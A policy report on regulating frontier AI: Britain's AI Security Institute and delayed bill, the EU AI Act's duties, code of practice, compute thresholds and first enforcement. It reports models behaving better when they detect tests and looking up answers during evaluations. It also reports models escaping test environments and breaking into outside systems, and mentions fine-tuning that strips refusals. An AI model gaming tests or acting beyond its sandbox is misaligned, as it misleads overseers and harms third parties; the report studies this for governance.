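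Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. This shows that models can often tell the difference when asked, but not that they change their behaviour as a result.

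Anthropic found some evidence that models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. During safety tests in 2025, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes produced text saying that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Testers need scenarios realistic enough that models can't make this distinction, and these become harder to build as models improve.

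Tests can also overstate what a model can do by itself if it looks up solutions online during the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, an article on the American centre's research blog, describes models that did this.

These problems weaken some test results more than others. If testers watch a model break into a realistic network, they have good evidence that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it didn't succeed with their tools in the time they had. Companies therefore couldn't use these tests to comply with a law that required proof of safety. Lawmakers could more easily require companies to run specified tests with at least a set amount of effort, keep the records and report serious results, because an inspector can check whether they did.

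### The case for keeping institutes out of regulation

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with people from industry, universities and civil society, argued that AISI should have a basis in law but not become a regulator. Companies share sensitive information with it partly because it can't punish them. An engineer who might report a worrying result to an AISI scientist would probably call a lawyer first if AISI could fine the company. AISI would then learn less about the models, and so would the ministers it advises.

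The paper also warned against making AISI responsible for testing everything. The companies that build and sell AI should have to show that it is legal and safe, perhaps by paying independent testers. AISI could then develop the methods those testers use. OpenAI asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that companies value an institute of this kind.

This is a good argument for separating testing from punishment, but not against giving another body the power to punish. The paper cited Britain's National Data Guardian, which advises on the use of health data and is legally independent but has no enforcement powers. A separate body, the Information Commissioner's Office, enforces data protection law. The paper also accepted that a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary.

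An advisory body doesn't have to depend on consent, either. America's National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines. It can subpoena evidence, and the law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Parliament could similarly give AISI a right to see models before release and limit how others could use what it learned. Companies might still volunteer less than they do now, and a subpoena gets investigators the documents they ask for, which may not include the ones they need. But AISI would no longer need a company's permission to start testing.

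### Britain's promised AI bill

Britain came close to legislating. In July 2024 the new Labour government announced that it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. Press reports described a short bill that would make companies' existing voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, giving it more independence from ministers.

If that bill had passed, it would have been a clear example of a promise becoming law. The Tony Blair Institute's paper warned, though, that some of the commitments would not translate easily into legal requirements. For example, a law that simply made the Seoul commitments binding would hold companies to limits they had written themselves. The paper recommended leaving technical details, such as thresholds and testing methods, to expert bodies that could update them.

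In early 2025 the UK government told a parliamentary committee that it agreed AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult shortly on binding rules and to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align themselves with the new Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill for a later session of Parliament that would also cover the dispute over training AI on copyrighted work, such as music and books. Broadening the bill gave it more potential opponents and delayed frontier safety rules by tying them to the copyright dispute.

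Incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, including one that AISI itself reported, revived the question of whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, put that question to the AI minister in a letter on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A week later, the government was reported to have rejected an emergency power to block dangerous models in Britain. It argued that a block would achieve little if the same systems remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quoted the BBC.

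On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions. The committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, was mainly concerned with harms such as sexualised deepfakes and biased profiling of prisoners. It wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk. Such a law would be much broader than the one ministers had planned in 2024, which would have covered only a handful of developers.

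A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on frontier models. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The missing pieces include most of the elements of an enforceable rule: a definition of acceptable risk, a legal right of access to models, independent verification of companies' claims, compulsory reporting of incidents and a power to stop a release. The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

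The UK government still preferred to start with international principles. Burnham had presented the idea to the UN in September, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government also couldn't agree on how far its own rules should go.

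In a BBC interview on 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. He argued that American and Chinese companies develop most frontier AI, and that Britain might lose access to their models if it passed a law, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He called an AI law "not something any one country could pass", according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

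Taken literally, that is wrong, since South Korea has passed one. The EU has gone further and given its AI Office compulsory powers over the same American companies, which still do business there. Reynolds has a better point about bargaining power. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, and a company that disliked its testing rules could release a model there months late without losing much. Access can also be fragile even without a British law, as Washington showed when it asked developers to stop sharing unreleased models with AISI.

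## How the EU turned company practice into legal duties

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sought to regulate AI by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT showed how many uses one model could have. By then, leading developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results, and the new chapter made several such practices compulsory.

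### The duties in the Act

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Many of the duties resemble promises companies had already made at the White House or in Seoul.

| Earlier promise | Duty in the AI Act | Which providers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish reports on each model's abilities and limits | Keep technical documents ready for the Commission's AI Office, and tell businesses that build on the model what they need to know | All |
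| None | Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content | All |
| Red-team models | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Systemic risk |
| Assess severe risks and keep them within thresholds | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Systemic risk |
| Share information about dangerous capabilities | Report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" | Systemic risk |
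| Protect unreleased model weights | Ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on | Systemic risk |

Legislators were negotiating the Act while companies were making their promises, so the resemblance doesn't prove that one was copied from the other. The European Commission's *Article 53* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduce the legal wording, which is not much more precise than the promises. "Adequate" cybersecurity is about as hard to check as the White House promise on model weights. The Act supplied the legal basis that the promises lacked, but somebody still had to work out what a company must do to comply.

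### The code of practice

The EU used a code of practice for that. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and copyright holders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They went through three drafts and missed their May deadline, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

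The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53, and the transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55, so it matters only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

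The Act requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", which could mean a day or a month. The code sets deadlines that an official can check. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to fifteen for some other harms.

### How the safety framework became part of the law

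The safety framework began as Anthropic's own practice and became a shared commitment at Seoul. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't mention frameworks. The code asks signatories to meet this requirement through a written Safety and Security Framework.

The code also says more than the Seoul commitments did about who is responsible. Its Commitment 8, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses, requires a company to allocate four responsibilities:

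- overseeing how the company handles risk
- owning the risks, which means managing them directly
- supporting and monitoring that work
- giving assurance that it is adequate

The company must describe the allocation in its framework. It must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

If a signatory skips an outside test that its framework requires before release, it departs from the code, which Paul, Weiss stresses is not legally binding. It also loses its easiest way to show that it assessed the risk, as Article 55 requires. The Commission can demand an explanation, and can fine the company if it finds a breach of that article. Article 55 still applies if the company leaves the code or rewrites its framework. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to drop its promise to pause by rewriting the document that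 contained it.

The French company Mistral faced no consequences when it missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. It has since signed the whole code, so if it offers a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a framework.

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. The code requires signatories to set criteria, justify them, and go ahead only if a model meets them, but it sets no common limit on risk. This is close to the Seoul commitments. The main improvement is that the Commission can reject a company's justification, although it would then have to show why the criteria were inadequate.

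### Signing, signing in part and refusing

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later shrank to 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter.

| Position | Companies | How they show compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed the whole code | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | By following the code |
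| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI | By following the code on systemic risk, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Did not sign | Meta, among others | By other means throughout |

None of the big Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, is on the list.

Signing the code simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that officials will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may count their efforts in their favour when setting a fine. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Office also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year, even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

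Only harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Signing the code doesn't create one. Under the Act, the code serves as a substitute until such standards exist. The Commission could approve the code through a further legal act that gives it general validity across the EU, which would bring it closer to ordinary law.

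Companies that don't sign the code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which a company compares its measures with the code's and explains how its approach satisfies the Act. For example, a company that tests for cyberattacks differently would describe its test and argue that it works at least as well. Non-signers may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how those companies work.

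The code also affects companies that rejected it. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, concludes from those requests that the office expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. A company could challenge this strict reading of a voluntary document in court, since the Act requires only adequate means of compliance, but few would want to be the first.

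### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines use training compute instead, because a company can't measure either directly and the Commission decided that a complete list of tasks was not feasible. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt.

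The draft guidelines had suggested 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the small models it was based on came from academics and nonprofits, and so were poor examples of what the Act should cover.

The 10²³ mark is only an indication. A model below it is still general-purpose if it can competently do many different things. A model that used 10²⁴ operations but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

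The threshold for systemic risk, set in the Act itself, is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still gave this figure in late July 2026.

### Estimating training compute

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

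*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the training compute, *P* the number of parameters (the model's numerical settings) and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

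6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is 3.6 times the systemic-risk threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, was about this size. A model trained on the same data could have about 111 billion parameters before crossing the threshold.

The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, so using the full count would overstate their compute. A company can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed it used. For example, 16,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about 65 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

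The company makes this estimate itself, and it should be accurate to within 30%. An error of that size hardly matters at 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above the threshold. But if a company reports 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

The company also has to know which computing to count. If it generates 100 examples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments whose only use was to teach its researchers something.

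### Why compute is a poor measure of capability

The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy". Its examples show that compute doesn't even track model size well. One of its reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ operations, because it trained on about eleven times as many tokens. Better methods and data can also produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

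Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, is a bigger gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of private training data for a 30-billion-parameter model, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in total. Writing the data takes about 8 × 10²³ operations, and training the smaller model takes 2.7 × 10²⁴. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the stronger model, so the total is 3.5 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold. The smaller model could therefore acquire some of the stronger model's dangerous knowledge and still fall below the threshold.

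Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when someone uses it, although the AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks showed that more of this computation can improve results without further training. The Act's drafters acknowledged in a recital, included in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release.

Compute still has one big advantage because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is probably the best first filter available, provided that officials can correct its mistakes.

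### How the Commission can correct the threshold

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends.

The provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores showing that the model is well behind the most advanced models. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because Article 55 already requires it to manage that risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider.

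The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission lists criteria such as the model's tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools. The distilled model described above could become subject to Article 55 this way, but only if officials noticed it. A provider may ask for a reassessment after six months.

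Because the Act compares models with "the most advanced" ones, the standard rises as the field advances. A model that led the field in 2024 may be unremarkable two years later, even though its ability to do harm hasn't changed. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure under the Act as technology improves. Raising it would spare developers of ordinary models needless paperwork, but could also exempt some models that are still dangerous.

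These duties depend on companies reporting their figures honestly. In November 2026, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, told EU leaders in a letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

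### Who is responsible for a modified model

Many businesses adapt someone else's model by training it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, such a business becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The rough test is whether the further training used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or another 5 trillion tokens of training. Most businesses use a tiny fraction of that. If the business can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a systemic-risk model.

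A Commission spokesperson said that businesses making small changes to a model should not be "unduly burdened", as The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported. A business whose changes are large enough for the rules to apply has to document only those changes under Article 53. If the original model had systemic risk, the business must also meet the duties in Article 55.

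The rule works well for paperwork but less well for safety, because the compute spent on a change is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A little extra training can remove a model's refusals to help with weapons or hacking. The person who does this doesn't become a provider under the one-third test, and the original company may have no control over the altered copy.

### Open weights

This problem is worst for models whose weights anyone can download, but the Act is more lenient towards them unless they pose a systemic risk. Their providers don't have to prepare the technical documents for the AI Office or other businesses, and foreign providers don't need a representative in the EU. The reasoning is that open models help research and that much about them is already public. The contents of their training data may not be, so providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary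 of that data.

The exemption doesn't cover every model that companies call "open". The licence must let everyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider can't charge for it or limit it to research. A licence also doesn't qualify if it requires large companies to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences did for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

An open model with systemic risk gets no exemption, so its provider must test it, manage its risks and report serious incidents. But once people have downloaded the weights, neither the provider nor the Commission can recall every copy, so the assessment before release matters much more than it does for a model that stays on the company's own servers.

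### Companies outside the EU

The Act applies wherever the provider is based, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when enforcement began. It covers models placed on the EU market. A company can do this by offering a chatbot or a download, or by using the model internally for work essential to a service it sells. Calling the product a "beta" makes no difference, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026).

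A foreign developer can avoid the duties if its terms clearly exclude the EU. If a European firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that firm becomes the provider. It would have to document a model that somebody else trained, which gives it a good reason to choose another supplier.

### Industry's objections

Before the duties took effect, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years because the rules were unclear and overlapping. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. xAI called the code's copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed the code but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

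Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the Commission's main reply was that the code reduces paperwork and gives signatories more legal certainty. Companies may also choose another way to comply, and the Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

Meta has a point about scope. Article 55 doesn't mention a healthy risk culture, but if Meta followed the Commission's suggestion of a gap analysis, it would still have to compare its measures with a code that calls for one. Its complaint about uncertainty is also fair, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. More than a year after the code came out, companies still needed clarification of who should be responsible for what, so the Commission published its analysis of Commitment 8.

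The objection about cost is weaker for the largest companies. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, computing alone for the 65-day training run in the earlier example would cost about $50 million, so its developer can afford some lawyers and safety testers. Many large companies already do the work. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), published two days before enforcement began, describes how OpenAI had matched its existing practices to the code. A model just above 10²³ operations, by contrast, would cost only about $140,000 to train at the same price. Its developer avoids Article 55, but even the lighter duties in Article 53 could be a noticeable expense for a small firm.

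### What the omnibus postponed

The EU amended the Act through a law known as the digital omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as toys and lifts by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance "heavier than expected". Industry got part of the delay it had asked for. Providers whose systems were generating synthetic content before August 2026 also got more time to label it, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

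The amendment weakened a duty already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and they now only have to take measures that support this. A legal guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore slightly too generous in concluding that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. Legislators also made the Act stricter in one area by banning AI systems for creating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

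The omnibus did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the 10²⁵ threshold. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The code is probably part of the reason this chapter escaped the delay. Companies with high-risk systems could argue that the standards telling them how to comply were unfinished. Developers of general-purpose models, however, had the code, a detailed document published a year earlier. Much of it was based on what the leading companies were already doing, and most of those companies had signed it.

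## The first enforcement of the EU's rules

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In the two weeks before, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models they were testing had reached the computer systems of other organisations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists "loss of control" among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. By 6 December the Commission had sent both companies formal questions but not opened a case against either.

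### The powers that began in August 2026

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can now do five things to a provider of general-purpose models:

- demand documents and answers
- evaluate a model, or appoint outside experts to do so
- require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk
- require it to restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it
- fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher

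For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the highest possible fine is 0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million. It could be ruinous for a small developer. If a start-up has sales of €20 million, the ceiling is three-quarters of a year's revenue. (The Act's better-known maximum of 7% applies to banned uses of AI.)

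Basing the ceiling on the preceding year's turnover helps fast-growing companies. If the $50 billion company had a turnover of $20 billion the year before, the ceiling falls to $600 million.

Even the full $1.5 billion fine may not deter a large company if the Commission is unlikely to detect the breach. If the chance of being caught and fined is one in ten, the expected fine is $150 million, or little more than one day's revenue. A company might gain more than that by doing less security work and releasing a model weeks earlier.

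Some breaches are much easier to detect, though. As Stan pointed out, the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request or blocking an evaluation. It always knows whether it got an answer, so refusing outright would almost certainly be detected and would be very expensive.

### From a request to a fine

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

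| Stage | What the Commission does | What the company must or may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | Asks for documents or answers | Must reply accurately and completely |
| Evaluation | Specifies the access it needs and sets a deadline | Must give access, but may question the experts' independence |
| Corrective measures | Requires safeguards or limits on the model's sale | Must comply, but may first offer commitments of its own |
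| Formal proceedings | Opens a case that could end in a fine | Must keep answering requests |
| Preliminary findings | Sends the company its provisional conclusions | May see the file and reply in writing |
| Decision | Fines the company or closes the case | May appeal to the EU's Court of Justice |

The Commission doesn't have to follow this order. It can ask questions, test models and require safeguards before it opens formal proceedings, and it may never open any. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

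The rules on evaluation give the AI Office far more power than Britain's AI Security Institute has. It can demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers it runs on. It can ask for everything the company's own employees can see, and more. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is sensible, because a company that knew the exact tests could prepare its next model for them.

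The Commission must check that outside experts are independent of AI companies. It has to consider shared owners, managers and staff, and any contracts with a provider in at least the past 12 months. The check makes a favourable result more credible but may rule out some of the best candidates, since many people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked with the companies that build them.

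The Commission can impose interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. This standard is much lower than the one for a fine.

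A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It can see the documents the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Only outside lawyers and experts it names in advance can read the rest of the file unredacted, and some of it may be withheld even from them.

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years from the breach. Time spent in court doesn't count. For a breach on 1 July 2026, a request on 1 October 2026 would move the deadline from July to October 2031, and further requests could extend it to July 2036. A company is therefore unlikely to escape a fine by stalling.

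### The incidents and the first requests

In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. An official said on 31 July that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally".

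The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler thought their title, "Simple request for information", understated their importance. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that week that there were two groups of requests. One group, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about it.

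The other group of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

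The copyright requests are easier to turn into cases, because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, while security is a matter of judgement.

More incidents came to light in September. The legal news service MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had targeted a German website. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission had also acknowledged by then that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act about an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

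The missing report matters beyond this one incident because the Commission can't watch tests on a company's private servers. It depends on the company, its employees or the victim to tell it when a test goes wrong. If companies can leave out an incident with little penalty, the Commission is less likely to detect other problems too. The Commission holds that the Act required a report, which also commits it to the view that the law covers at least some incidents during testing.

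In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An incomplete answer to a formal request can lead to a fine, even though volunteering an incomplete account breaks no rule.

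Virkkunen spoke about the requests twice that month without naming either company. On 9 October she told the AI Act's scientific advisers that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules".

The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

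On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open in December or January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Opening a case would not mean that either company had broken the law.

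### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The argument against the Commission starts with the Act's scope. The Act applies to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments kept this wording. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. On the most natural reading, the Act doesn't cover a model that has never left the laboratory.

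The exemption is reasonable because researchers try out many models that nobody will ever use, and regulating each one would produce a lot of paperwork and very little safety. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation". Such laws usually assume that a product can't hurt the public until somebody sells it, but a model that can act over the internet may harm strangers during a test. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the risk arises when the technology becomes available, before any public release.

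In reply, the Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, so on this view the duties begin long before anyone could buy the model.

Parts of the Act support the view that it applies to models still in development. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. A company may also have to notify the Commission of a powerful model before training ends, which would be odd if the Act applied only to finished models.

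A company could answer that these provisions tell it what it must have done by the time it releases a model, so it has no duty under them if it never releases the model. Suppose two companies run the same careless test and each company's model hacks a hospital. One company later sells its model in Europe, and the other scraps its model, perhaps because the test went wrong. On this reading, only the first company could have broken the Act, although both hospitals suffered the same harm.

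#### When internal use counts as a sale

The Commission's second argument would cover some models that a company never sells. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market. It plans to decide case by case.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, sets out how this could work. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as an interface and tools. The argument has three steps:

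1. A company builds its new model into a system, such as a programming agent for its own engineers.
2. The engineers start using the agent. The Act counts this as putting the system into service, because that term includes a provider's own use.
3. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system of its own and put that system into service.

If each step holds, the duties for models apply before the public can use the model. This would matter a great deal, because companies often use their best models internally first. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones.

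This argument has several weak points. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but cannot create a duty by itself. Recital 97 also exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The company's own use must also take place in the EU, while the largest developers do most of their work in America. Pistillo suggests that it might be enough for employees in Europe to use the system, or for the company to use its output there.

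The argument also fits ordinary work better than testing. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a program is using it, but a researcher who gives the same agent a hacking exercise is testing what it can do, and the exemption protects testing. The Commission would have a much stronger case if the company had already been using the model elsewhere in its business.

Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which a company places a model on the market simply by making it available to its own staff in the EU for business purposes. He concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats as separate events.

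The code of practice gives the Commission some further support. Its drafters clearly had internal use in mind, since they listed the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk and asked signatories to describe how they have used a model to develop or evaluate other models. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the scope of the law it helps companies follow.

#### When a test escapes

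The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and a model that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes and starts operating outside.

However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This describes a planned trial, such as putting a driverless bus on a public road. A company whose model escaped could reply that it had planned to keep the model contained. Also, if the duties began only when a model escaped, the company would have had no duty to assess the risk or secure the test beforehand, when doing so could have prevented the harm.

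The exemption covers only testing *before* a model reaches the market, so it also matters which models were involved. MLex described OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident as unreleased, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that they included the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI couldn't rely on the exemption for that model, whether or not it covered the other one.

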